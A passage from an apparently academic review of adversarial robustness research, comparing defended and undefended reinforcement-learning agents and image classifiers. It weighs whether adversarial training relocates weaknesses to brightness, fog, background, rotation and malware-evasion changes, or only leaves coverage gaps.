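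An even spectrum is consistent with the 2024 maps, because a pattern confined to a small spot contains a wide range of frequencies, and a single bright pixel contains all of them equally. The spectra also tended to change orientation, with the undefended agent's extending along one axis and the defended agent's along the other. The KMAP pictures of RoadRunner may offer a parallel, because a narrow row's spectrum extends vertically and a narrow column's extends horizontally. This evidence supports a change in the shape and position of the sensitive region better than it supports a general move to low frequencies.

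### Repetition without replication

These claims appear in several papers. Korkmaz presented the pixel maps at a workshop in *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The Fourier result appeared in *Adversarially Trained Neural Policies in the Fourier Domain* and again in Korkmaz's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in the Frequency Domain*. Korkmaz's later summary, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restates that defended agents learn a new set of non-robust features and reprints the 2022 transfer results a page later, but does not discuss how the two fit together.

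All of these come from one author and cover one defence and at most four games. No other group appears to have repeated the KMAP or RA-NLD comparisons. The 2026 work includes RADIAL and a newer defence, but it examines the accuracy of their Q-values and does not map their sensitivities.

A useful replication would train several undefended agents from different random starting points and map them all. If two undefended RoadRunner agents differed as much as Korkmaz's defended and undefended ones, the change from rows to a column would be weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. Some indirect evidence suggests that undefended agents would differ less. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Korkmaz computed a direction on one variant of DDQN in Pong and applied it to four variants, including the original. All four lost all their points. But Pong agents also lost nearly all their points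 to directions computed in other games, so the result may reflect how fragile Pong agents are rather than how closely their weaknesses match.

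## Defended agents under changes they were not trained on

A sensitivity map can show that a defended agent responds to different parts of the picture, but not how many points the agent loses as a result. To measure that loss, researchers change what agents see in ways the training did not cover and compare the scores. Korkmaz did this in the 2023 paper with six changes to the game screen, and concluded that standard training produces more robust agents than adversarial training. The paper's main table does not support that conclusion. A second experiment, which varied the size of the changes, gives better evidence that a weakness moved.

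### Six changes to the screen, and a measure of the loss

Korkmaz trained agents with standard DDQN, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, and then altered every frame they saw. The first change adjusts contrast and brightness by replacing each pixel value s with αs + β. In BankHeist, α was 1.2 and β was 40, so a pixel at 100 became 160. The second replaces each pixel with the median of a small block around it, which blurs the picture. The others rotate the picture, shift it, tilt its perspective, or add the artefacts of heavy image compression. Most of the settings look mild; in BankHeist, for example, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction.

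An attacker could apply any of these changes without knowing anything about the agent's network. Because the changes are chosen without using gradients, gradient masking cannot make an agent look more robust than it is.

The measure of damage is the impact:

impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

The minimum is the lowest score the game allows. A Pong agent that wins by 21 points on clean frames and loses by 19.4 on altered ones has an impact of 40.4/42, or 0.96. An impact of 0 means that the change did not lower the agent's score, and 1 means that the agent scored the minimum. Dividing by the gap between each agent's clean score and the minimum makes agents with different clean scores comparable, but the result does not show what those scores were. It also cannot distinguish between two agents that have both fallen to the minimum.

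Korkmaz reports the average impact over ten independent runs:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: undefended | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
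| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### Why the table cannot rank the agents

Thirty-two of the 36 entries are above 0.95 because Korkmaz reused, unchanged, the settings from an earlier experiment on undefended agents, where they had wiped out nearly the whole score in both of these games. Korkmaz points out that this avoids tuning the changes against the defended agents. It also puts the undefended agents at the top of the scale, where a defended agent has almost no room to do worse.

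No defended agent in the table scores more than 0.038 below the undefended one. The largest deficit is for compression in Pong, where the defended agents lost by 21 points and the undefended one by about 19.4. This difference is too small to guide a choice between agents, and it is only slightly larger than the standard error of the undefended agent's score, 0.032.

Defended agents had plenty of room to do better than undefended ones, and in a few cases they did. All four entries below 0.95 belong to defended agents. Under blur in BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.003 of its score and the undefended agent lost 0.983, a difference about 26 times as large as the biggest one in favor of an undefended agent. The RADIAL agent lost 0.985 under the same blur, so the SA-DDQN agent's protection was not a general effect of adversarial training.

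Korkmaz's spatial-frequency explanation does not fit these results well. Blur hardly affected the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist, as one would expect if it had learned to resist high-frequency changes, but compression, which is also a high-frequency change, reduced its performance by 0.960. Changing brightness and contrast, the low-frequency change, should have hurt the SA-DDQN agent more than the undefended agent, but in BankHeist it hurt the SA-DDQN agent less.

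### The brightness sweep

Korkmaz then tested changes in compression, brightness, rotation and contrast at a range of strengths. For brightness, values of β from 3.1 to 20 brought the impact close to 1 for the defended agent but had a negligible effect on the undefended one.

The main table tests a brightness shift of 40 combined with extra contrast, where both kinds of agent fail, so it could not show how they differ at smaller shifts. Between 3.1 and 20, the defended agent fails and the undefended agent keeps playing. If the brightness shift β counts grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, as the settings elsewhere in the paper suggest, a shift of 3.1 is only about three times the change that the defended agent was trained to withstand.

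The result therefore counts as relocation, but it is unclear how far it generalises. Korkmaz gives the range for "the adversarially trained policy" without naming the game or the defence in the text, and does not say whether the ten runs were ten games by one network or ten separately trained networks. If it was one network, the collapse could be a quirk of that network. Korkmaz also writes that defended agents were less robust "across a wide range of parameters". That may be true of the four changes in the sweep, but it doesn't show that defended agents are less robust in general, and the blur result in BankHeist is a clear exception.

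### A second test of the same changes

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, applied four of these changes to standard DQN and SA-DQN agents. The table gives the agents' game scores. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, the undefended agent averaged 34.1 on clean frames.

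| Change | Pong: undefended | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: undefended | Freeway: SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

The defended agent did better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in two, both of them geometric changes in Freeway. Adversarial training could have moved a small weakness to those changes, or the defended agent could have been weaker at Freeway to begin with. Sun and colleagues do not give its clean score, so the second explanation can't be ruled out.

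In Pong, the defended agent still won by 11 points under a brightness change that made the undefended agent lose every point. This runs against Korkmaz's sweep, but the two groups trained different networks and may have used different brightness settings, so neither result refutes the other. Together, the results suggest that the effect of adversarial training on brightness sensitivity varies from agent to agent, and that a claim about defended agents in general would require testing many more of them.

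Sun and colleagues also object to calling the larger changes imperceptible. Korkmaz had measured visibility with LPIPS, a score that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. By that score, a three-degree rotation in Pong is much closer to the original frame (0.10) than a Carlini-Wagner perturbation is (0.61). Sun and colleagues reply that a person can easily spot such a rotation. They are right that LPIPS does not show what a player would notice. But visibility matters more for an attacker who has to hide than for whether a weakness moved, because a tilted camera is a problem for an agent whether or not anyone can see the tilt.

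Results from a third agent in the same test show that the altered frames still contained the information needed to play, and that the other agents failed to use it. The third agent used DMBP, a defence that estimates the true frame from the recent ones and passes the estimate to an ordinary agent. It won Pong by 20 points under both blur and the brightness change, and by 14.6 under rotation.

### Frames that show something else

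Sun and colleagues' paper is mainly about an attack called SHIFT, which alters the content of the scene. It can remove a pedestrian from a crossing in a driving simulator or add a nonexistent car in Freeway.

The attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Sun and colleagues train the model to generate the next frame of a game from the four preceding frames and actions, so that its pictures look like real play. During the attack they adjust the unfinished picture s̃ at every step:

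s̃ ← s̃ − Γ ∇Q(s, π(s̃))

Here s is the true state, π(s̃) is the action that the agent would take on seeing s̃, and the gradient is with respect to s̃. The adjustment moves the picture towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. Γ sets the strength of this adjustment. A second network, trained to reproduce ordinary frames, then corrects pictures that it cannot reproduce well. One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, keeps each picture consistent with what actually happened in the preceding frames. Another, SHIFT-I, keeps it consistent with the false frames that the agent has already seen, so the agent sees a course of events that did not happen.

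The study includes an undefended DQN agent. The scores are averages over ten runs in which SHIFT-O altered every frame. CAR-DQN is a newer defence that trains on the largest error in the Q-values. Doom is a shooting game, and AirSim is the driving simulator.

| Environment | Γ: undefended / defended | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | SA-DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
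| Freeway | 6 / 4.5 | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| Doom | 4.5 / 2.5 | 75.4 | −354 | −375 | −335 |
| BankHeist | 4 / 4 | 680 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| RoadRunner | 6 / 6 | 13,500 | 0 | 480 | 1,100 |
| AirSim | 0.5 / 0.5 | 40.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

The defences seem to help a good deal in Freeway, but the undefended agent there also faced a stronger push, which Sun and colleagues found makes the attack more effective. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, where the push was equal, the defended agents kept at most a few per cent of the undefended agent's clean score, so only a little of their protection carried over to changes they were not trained on.

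AirSim is the only environment where both defended agents scored clearly below the undefended one under an attack of equal strength. Adversarial training may have moved their weaknesses, or they may have driven worse even without an attack, and it is impossible to tell which without their clean scores. When the attacker could alter only a quarter of the frames, SA-DQN still scored far below the undefended agent (6.7 against 20.8), but CAR-DQN scored about the same (20.7).

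A more basic problem with using SHIFT to test robustness is that it is designed to break the condition Li and colleagues set, that a perturbation counts only if the best action stays the same. If SHIFT removes a pedestrian from the picture, even an agent with perfect vision would drive on, because that is the right response to an empty crossing. An agent that stopped anyway would also have to stop at crossings that really were empty, unless it could check the frame against earlier ones or another sensor. A low score under SHIFT therefore shows that the agent relies on its camera, which is dangerous in a car but is a different fault from losing at Pong because the screen is slightly brighter.

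DMBP handled blur and rotation well but lost Pong by 14 points when SHIFT-O altered every frame. It reconstructs a plausible frame from its input, which doesn't help when SHIFT's altered frame is already plausible.

### Onions on the counter

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, changed the agent's environment but let the agent observe it accurately. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. A single agent controlled both cooks. Before play began, an attacker could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. Ordinary play could also have produced any of the resulting kitchens.

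Wang and Liu chose the changes by recording the agent's normal games and using gradients to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of its usual actions. They discarded changes that the agent had often seen in those games. They trained five agents per method and played 100 games for each altered kitchen. Their comparison includes RADIAL, trained with the usual budget of 1/255, and an undefended control given extra training to match their defence.

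| Kitchen layout | Undefended: normal | Undefended: attacked | RADIAL: normal | RADIAL: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 36.8 | 273.6 | 103.1 |
| Cross | 399.5 | 5.0 | 287.6 | 51.1 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 39.4 | 204.6 | 15.1 |
| Double Counters | 304.7 | 9.3 | 218.4 | 53.3 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 10.8 | 202.2 | 14.7 |
| Clear Div. | 549.5 | 4.9 | 303.5 | 25.3 |

With a few onions misplaced, the undefended agents lost between 88% and 99% of their normal score, and the RADIAL agents lost between 62% and 93%. The RADIAL agents outscored the undefended ones in five of the six layouts under this change, although they normally scored lower in all of them. Training against tiny pixel changes did not remove the large weakness to rearranged kitchens but, if anything, slightly reduced it. This is a coverage gap, except possibly in Double Rings.

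RADIAL's advantage may be smaller than it looks. In Cross, its agents scored 51.1 against changes chosen by the gradient-based attack and 47.9 against random ones. Since the attack did no more harm than random changes, it probably missed the worst kitchens, perhaps because gradients are less informative about an agent trained to keep its outputs steady. Random changes do not depend on gradients, and under them RADIAL beat the control in four layouts and lost in two. Some protection therefore probably carried over, though less consistently than the results under the targeted attack suggest.

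### Two benchmarks that test filters

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many attacks and defences under common rules, but neither includes an adversarially trained agent. The defences they test are filters, which process each observation before it reaches an unchanged network. The benchmarks can therefore show coverage gaps and side effects, but not whether adversarial training moves a weakness.

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested six agents on a moon-landing game and a motorway simulator. They ran every combination of attack and filter, including none, for a total of 192 configurations and 115,200 games. For each configuration, they plotted the average return against the attack budget and divided the area under the curve by the area for the same agent without attack or filter. A value of 1 means the agent performed as well as it did with neither.

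Mohan and colleagues also tested every attack without a filter, so readers can distinguish the harm done by the filters from the harm done by the attacks. A DQN lander kept 0.793 of its clean performance under a one-step gradient attack. Averaging the last three observations raised this slightly, to 0.805, while a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it trusted lowered it to −2.018. With the detector, the values under the two other attacks were almost the same, at −2.019 and −2.027, which suggests that nearly all the damage came from the detector.

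A ratio to the clean score, like Korkmaz's impact, means little when the clean score is poor. In the benchmark, a lander trained with another algorithm, PPO, scored above 1 under several attacks, as if the attacks had improved it. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the agent already playing almost randomly, so small disturbances sometimes helped.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four agents with world models. Such agents learn to predict how a scene will develop and use those predictions in learning how to act. The tests covered 20 simulated control tasks, with 20 runs for each result. All the attacks changed pixels within the same kind of limit, but they targeted different parts of the agent, such as its choice of action, its estimate of how well things are going, or its memory of the scene.

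The most damaging target varied across the 80 pairs of agent and task. Lowering the agent's estimate of the situation's value did the most damage in 32 pairs, and making its choice of action more random did the most in 28. Pushing the agent away from the action it would normally take, which is closest to what SA-DQN trains against, did the most in only 12. So a test that uses one attack can miss much of an agent's weakness even when the type and size of the perturbation stay the same.

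ARB4WM scores a filter by the share of the lost points that it wins back:

recovery = (filtered score under attack − unfiltered score under attack) / (clean score − unfiltered score under attack)

Image compression and median smoothing recovered the most performance against attacks that ignored the filter, but they also lost the most when attacks accounted for it. Much of their apparent benefit therefore depended on the attacker overlooking the filter, and the underlying weakness remained. This resembles gradient masking more than a weakness that has moved.

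### What the builders of defences promise

People who develop robust agents can fairly answer many of these results by pointing out that a defence is meant to work only within its threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) confines the attacker to an ℓ∞ budget around the true observation. The paper treats changes to the environment's dynamics, to the agent's actions and to its rewards as separate problems with their own assumptions, and makes no experimental comparison with methods for them. By this standard, RADIAL's collapse in a rearranged kitchen doesn't contradict any claim made for it.

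Pointing out that a defense promises robustness only within its threat model is a reasonable answer to coverage gaps, but less so to relocation, because the training can remove robustness the agent already had. An agent that was safe under a small change in brightness may be helpless under the same change after training, and a buyer who reads only the threat model will not learn of this loss. Whether the new robustness is worth the loss depends on which changes the agent will meet. An outdoor camera will meet changes in brightness far more often than it will meet an attacker who computes gradients.

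Builders can also reply that the studies rely on old defences. SA-DQN appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and RADIAL in 2021, and newer methods may cope better with changes they were not trained on. DMBP's scores under blur and rotation are some evidence of this. When Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned its image model on randomly rotated and shifted frames, the defended agent won Pong by 20 points even with the screen rotated three degrees.

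Wang and Liu trained agents directly on the new changes. Their method first teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it does in normal ones, then continues ordinary reinforcement learning in both. In Cross, the resulting agents scored 196.3 under attack, against 5.0 for the undefended control. They also beat the control in the normal kitchen in all six layouts, so the extra robustness did not appear to reduce clean performance here.

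Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address the size of the attacks used in training. A fixed size is too strong in some situations and too weak in others. An agent on a narrow bridge may have no way to cross if the attacker hides the edges, and it learns nothing from falling every time. In an open field the same attack may be too mild to teach it anything. Their method adjusts the strength in each state so that a chosen fraction α of the return at stake stays within reach:

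best return still possible ≥ worst case + α × (normal − worst case)

If the best possible return is 100 normally and 20 under the strongest attack, an α of 0.3 means the attacker must leave the agent able to achieve a return of at least 44. Schott and colleagues report that agents trained with intermediate values of α withstand a wide range of attack sizes, still perform well without an attack, and do better than agents trained at a fixed attack size or at sizes drawn at random.

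An agent trained on a range of perturbation sizes might well withstand the brightness change. Brightening every pixel by one grey level is within the usual training budget, and brightening every pixel by ten is the same change made larger. Rotating the screen is a different kind of change, so robustness to larger pixel changes may not carry over to it.

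## Comparisons of defended and undefended classifiers

Most of the Atari studies compare only a few agents, and some omit the clean scores needed to tell whether an agent's weakness moved or the agent just plays badly. Both problems are easier to avoid with image classifiers, because a researcher can test dozens of networks on the same altered pictures and count the errors over thousands of examples with known answers. The idea that adversarial training shifts a network's weakness towards low frequencies also came from research on classifiers, two years before Korkmaz applied it to agents.

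Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so comparisons of classifiers, like those of agents, have to account for clean accuracy. Dividing a network's accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on unaltered ones gives the share of its accuracy that it keeps. Some well-known results look different when measured this way.

### The Fourier heat map

Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped classifiers cope with noise and many kinds of blur, but made them worse at handling fog and changes of contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out to explain this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The test pictures came from CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.66% for the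 undefended network and 55.29% for the defended one.

Yin and colleagues suspected that spatial frequency was the reason. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect an image's low frequencies, while random noise has far more high-frequency energy than a natural picture. To see which frequencies harm a network, they add one wave at a time to its input:

X̃ = X + r v U

A Fourier heat map shows a classifier's error rate when waves of different frequencies and orientations are added to its test pictures. Each picture X becomes X + rvU, where U is a wave of a single frequency and orientation with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The colour of each point on the map gives the error rate on 1,000 test pictures for one wave, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

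The heat map shows how much harm a fixed amount of each frequency does, because both networks receive waves of the same strength. This avoids the main problem with the Atari spectra, which show only which frequencies the successful attacks used. Gradient masking is also not a concern, because the waves don't depend on the network's gradients.

The undefended network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The defended network made far fewer at high frequencies, but the central zone in which it made few errors was smaller. A network trained on pictures with random noise showed the same pattern. Yin and colleagues also mapped networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but those maps cover noise training, not adversarial training.

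A second test used random noise filtered to a narrow band of frequencies and scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 8. For a small colour picture from CIFAR-10, this is a root-mean-square change of at least 37 grey levels. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the undefended network had less than half the error rate of either defended network. With high-frequency noise, both defended networks did much better than the undefended one.

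The low-frequency result is weaker evidence about the adversarially trained network than it seems. On clean pictures, the undefended network had an error rate of 3.7% and the adversarially trained one 12.8%, so the undefended network would have had less than half the error even if the noise had harmed neither. The result is stronger evidence about the noise-trained network, because its error rate was less than twice the undefended network's on clean pictures, at 6.3%, but more than twice the undefended network's under low-frequency noise.

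### Fog, contrast and brightness

The full CIFAR-10-C results allow a fairer comparison because they include clean accuracy. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) provides a second set of results for larger photographs from 25 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each network keeps. The CIFAR-10-C figures average all five severity levels, and the ImageNet figures use the second level.

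| Change | CIFAR-10-C: undefended | CIFAR-10-C: defended | ImageNet subset: undefended | ImageNet subset: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 93% | 83% | 53% | 17% |
| Contrast | 85% | 88% | 48% | 23% |
| Brightness | 99% | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 88% | 96% | 70% | 71% |
| JPEG compression | 83% | 98% | 88% | 97% |

Fog harms the defended network more than the undefended one in both sets. In the ImageNet subset, accuracy in fog falls from 44.6% without the defence to 13.7% with it, while clean accuracy falls only from 84.6% to 81.8%. The drop in fog is so large that the defence very likely made this weakness worse, even though Krishnamachari and colleagues don't report how much results vary across training runs.

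The results for contrast disagree. In the ImageNet subset, the defended network keeps less than half the share that the undefended one keeps. In CIFAR-10-C, it keeps slightly more. The well-known fall from 85.66% to 55.29% at the highest severity must come from a different pair of networks, because the undefended network in Yin and colleagues' table averages 82.3% over all five severities, and that average should not be lower than the score on the severest one. Contrast sensitivity therefore seems to grow by quite different amounts in networks trained on the same photographs.

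Brightness fits the frequency account worst. Brightening adds roughly the same amount to every pixel, so it is an extremely low-frequency change, yet the defended networks lose almost no accuracy under it. Adversarial training therefore doesn't make networks worse at handling all low-frequency changes. Fog and reduced contrast both shrink the differences between light and dark regions, while brightening mostly preserves them, and this distinction may matter more than frequency.

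Yin and colleagues' results also show that the choice of summary can change which network looks better. Averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, the defended network's accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 77.3% for the undefended network. But its mean corruption error was worse, at 108 compared with 100. This standard score, on which lower is better, divides the network's error on each kind of damage by the undefended network's error on the same kind, then averages the ratios. Under brightening, the defended network's error was 13.0% and the undefended network's was 5.1%, a ratio of 2.6. Brightening had lowered the defended network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so most of the difference came from its lower accuracy on undamaged images.

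A further experiment supports part of the frequency account. Yin and colleagues trained an ordinary network behind a filter that removed fine detail from every picture. The network kept 89% of its clean accuracy in fog and 75% under contrast changes, less than the unfiltered network in both cases. A network that cannot use fine detail evidently relies more on coarse patterns and loses more accuracy when they fade. The filter only partly reproduced the effects of adversarial training, doing more harm under contrast changes and less in fog.

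### Whether the shift depends on the photographs

Krishnamachari and colleagues also measure frequency sensitivity directly. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, apply a Fourier transform, and add up the squared amplitudes |F(u,v)|² of all waves at about the same frequency k:

P_k = (1/P_total) × Σ |F(u,v)|², summed over all waves with frequency k

Defended networks had their largest shares at low frequencies on all three datasets tested (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs). Undefended networks had their largest shares at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on SVHN. Like Korkmaz's spectra, these shares do not show how large the sensitivity is, because dividing by P_total removes the overall size of the gradient.

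In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) dispute that adversarial training generally shifts a network's focus from high frequencies to low ones. They modified PGD so that each attack could use only one of 64 frequencies, and compared defended with undefended networks at the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the undefended network and low-frequency attacks against the defended one. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, the frequencies ranked in much the same order of effectiveness against both kinds of network, and the defended networks were more robust across the spectrum.

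As with the Atari spectra, even the reversal on CIFAR-10 shows only a change in which attack works best.

Maiya and colleagues' ImageNet result is compatible with the collapse in fog because the two tests use changes of very different sizes. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most about four grey levels, which the training covered, whereas fog changes a picture far more. Adversarial training can make a network less sensitive to small changes at every frequency but more sensitive to a large, smooth one. A test that uses only changes as small as those in training would miss that weakness, whichever frequencies it covers.

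### Backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make a classifier rely more on the scene around an object. The background of a photograph often helps predict the correct label; boats, for example, usually appear on water. A feature is called spurious if it correlates with the correct label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct. Features of the object itself are called core features.

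Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested this on twenty defended ImageNet classifiers, one for each combination of two network sizes, two norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five training budgets per norm. An undefended network of each size served as the control.

One test used ImageNet-9, a set of pictures with replaced backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, so a dog might appear in a garden taken from a different dog photograph. In the other, it comes from a picture chosen at random. Both versions contain the same kind of cut-and-paste artifacts, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network relies on the background matching the object.

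This background gap was larger than the undefended control's in nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations and in five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. For the larger network with the largest ℓ2 budget, accuracy was 18.9% lower in relative terms with a random background than with a matching one, compared with 9.7% lower for the undefended network. Because these losses are relative, they already allow for the defended network's lower overall accuracy, which was 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 75.8% for the undefended network.

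A second test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's features and trained only a new final layer, using pictures in which 95% of the birds were in their usual surroundings. They then compared accuracy on birds in usual and unusual surroundings. The accuracy gap was larger than the control's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks, and it tended to increase with the training budget.

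The ℓ∞ results are close to an even split, so they show no general increase in reliance on backgrounds. Tests that add noise to one part of the picture at a time also gave mixed results. ℓ2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to noise on the core region in both a ten-class and a thousand-class task, while ℓ∞ training did so only in the ten-class task. In some larger networks, ℓ∞ training appeared to reduce reliance on backgrounds. A theorem by Moayeri and colleagues about simple linear models predicts a difference between the norms, but they acknowledge that it doesn't explain these reductions.

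To check that lower clean accuracy was not causing the effect, they compared accuracy on two other collections of pictures. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage across the whole picture, so the background remains as good a clue as before. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, which makes the background misleading. As the defence became stronger, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell faster.

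The control rules out the simplest objection, that defended networks are worse at everything. It does not isolate the effect of backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. It also does not show that a less accurate undefended network would lose accuracy on ObjectNet in proportion to its clean accuracy. Two networks in the collection could be compared to test this, the larger network defended with an ℓ2 budget of 1 (70.4% clean accuracy) and the smaller undefended network (69.8%). If the defended network did clearly worse on ObjectNet, clean accuracy could not be the reason.

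Moayeri and colleagues also gave undefended networks a spurious feature and then attacked them. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes red and most in the other five green. The more reliable the tint was as a clue, the more accurate the network was under attack, and this improvement was up to four times as large as the improvement on clean pictures. An attacker limited to small changes cannot remove a strong tint, so a network that uses it is harder to fool while the tint remains reliable. Training that rewards only resistance to small attacks therefore does not discourage networks from relying on such a feature.

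### Robustness that does not carry over

The fog and background results compare a defended network with an undefended one on changes outside its training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, made this comparison more systematically for attacks. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack at various strengths, then tested every network against 32 attacks, which were the same five types at six or seven strengths each. Three types limited the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the change. The fourth altered the numbers that encode a picture in the JPEG format, and the fifth, elastic deformation, warped the picture by moving its pixels along a smooth flow.

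Strong training against elastic deformation improved accuracy on strong elastic attacks but lowered it on all the other types, so defending against one type of change appears to have made others more harmful. However, Kang and colleagues seem to compare strong elastic training with weaker elastic training, so the result does not establish that the strongly trained networks did worse than an undefended one. Lower clean accuracy could also account for part of the loss. Kang and colleagues deliberately set the top training strength high enough to reduce clean accuracy substantially, and they do not adjust the other scores for that.

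Their comparison of the two common norms, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, is less open to this doubt. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but more accurate under every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues take this as some evidence for choosing ℓ2 training. But it was ℓ2 training that made Moayeri and colleagues' networks rely more on backgrounds, so which defence appears broader depends on the held-out changes tested.

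The range of attack strengths matters as much as the choice of attacks. An attack tested only at high strengths will look more dangerous than one tested at low strengths. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing unequal ranges, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results. Their remedy is to test each type of attack from a strength that barely affects training up to one that substantially lowers accuracy or would confuse a person.

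*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found that defending a malware detector against one of two attacks gave almost no protection against the other, but there was little sign that it made the detector more vulnerable to the other. The detector turns a Windows program into a picture and classifies it with an image network. The first attack, PGD, changes every pixel of the picture slightly, whether or not a working program could produce the result. The second, MalGuise, edits the program itself by redirecting some of its internal calls through added code that does nothing, so the malware still works but looks different.

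The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against some of the detectors tested, and what share of unaltered malware each one caught.

| Detector | PGD at 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD training, weakest version | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| PGD training, strongest version | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise training, light version | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
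| MalGuise training, heavy version | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

MalGuise succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six PGD-trained detectors, and 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector. The results varied by about 7 to 14 points from month to month, so these differences are too small to show that the weakness grew or shrank. PGD succeeded 100% of the time both before and after MalGuise training. That rate could not have risen, so it cannot show whether the training made the detectors easier to fool with PGD. On this evidence, both results are coverage gaps.

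Li and colleagues counted attacks only on malware that all the detectors caught when it was unaltered. This removes the effect of clean accuracy, but it also obscures a serious drawback of the heavy MalGuise training. The detector trained this way missed 68.7% of unaltered malware, while the undefended one missed 29.7%. Many malware authors could therefore evade it without an attack, which its excellent score of 3.2% does not reflect.

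### Weaknesses that defended networks share

If adversarial training pushes different networks towards the same features, their remaining weaknesses may become more alike. An attacker could then build an attack on a public defended network and use it against a private one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this with ImageNet classifiers in *Defense That Attacks*. They built attacks on defended and undefended versions of four networks, then applied them to defended and undefended versions of eight larger networks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy under these attacks.

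| Attack made on | Undefended targets (clean: 78.3%) | Defended targets (clean: 64.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Defended networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Defended networks kept about 75% of their clean accuracy against attacks made on undefended networks, but only about 20% against attacks made on other defended networks. Undefended networks kept 34% of their clean accuracy against that second group of attacks. The defended networks therefore do worse than the undefended ones on this set of altered pictures, even after correcting for clean accuracy, which counts as relocation under the definition used here.

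The relocation is limited, however. Awad and colleagues trained the defended networks against changes of only two grey levels. A direct PGD attack of five grey levels already cut their accuracy to between 2.8% and 12.8%, so they had little robustness left at sixteen grey levels. The undefended targets were ready-made networks with their own training procedures, so they were not exact matches. An attacker with full access to an undefended network would also not need a borrowed attack.

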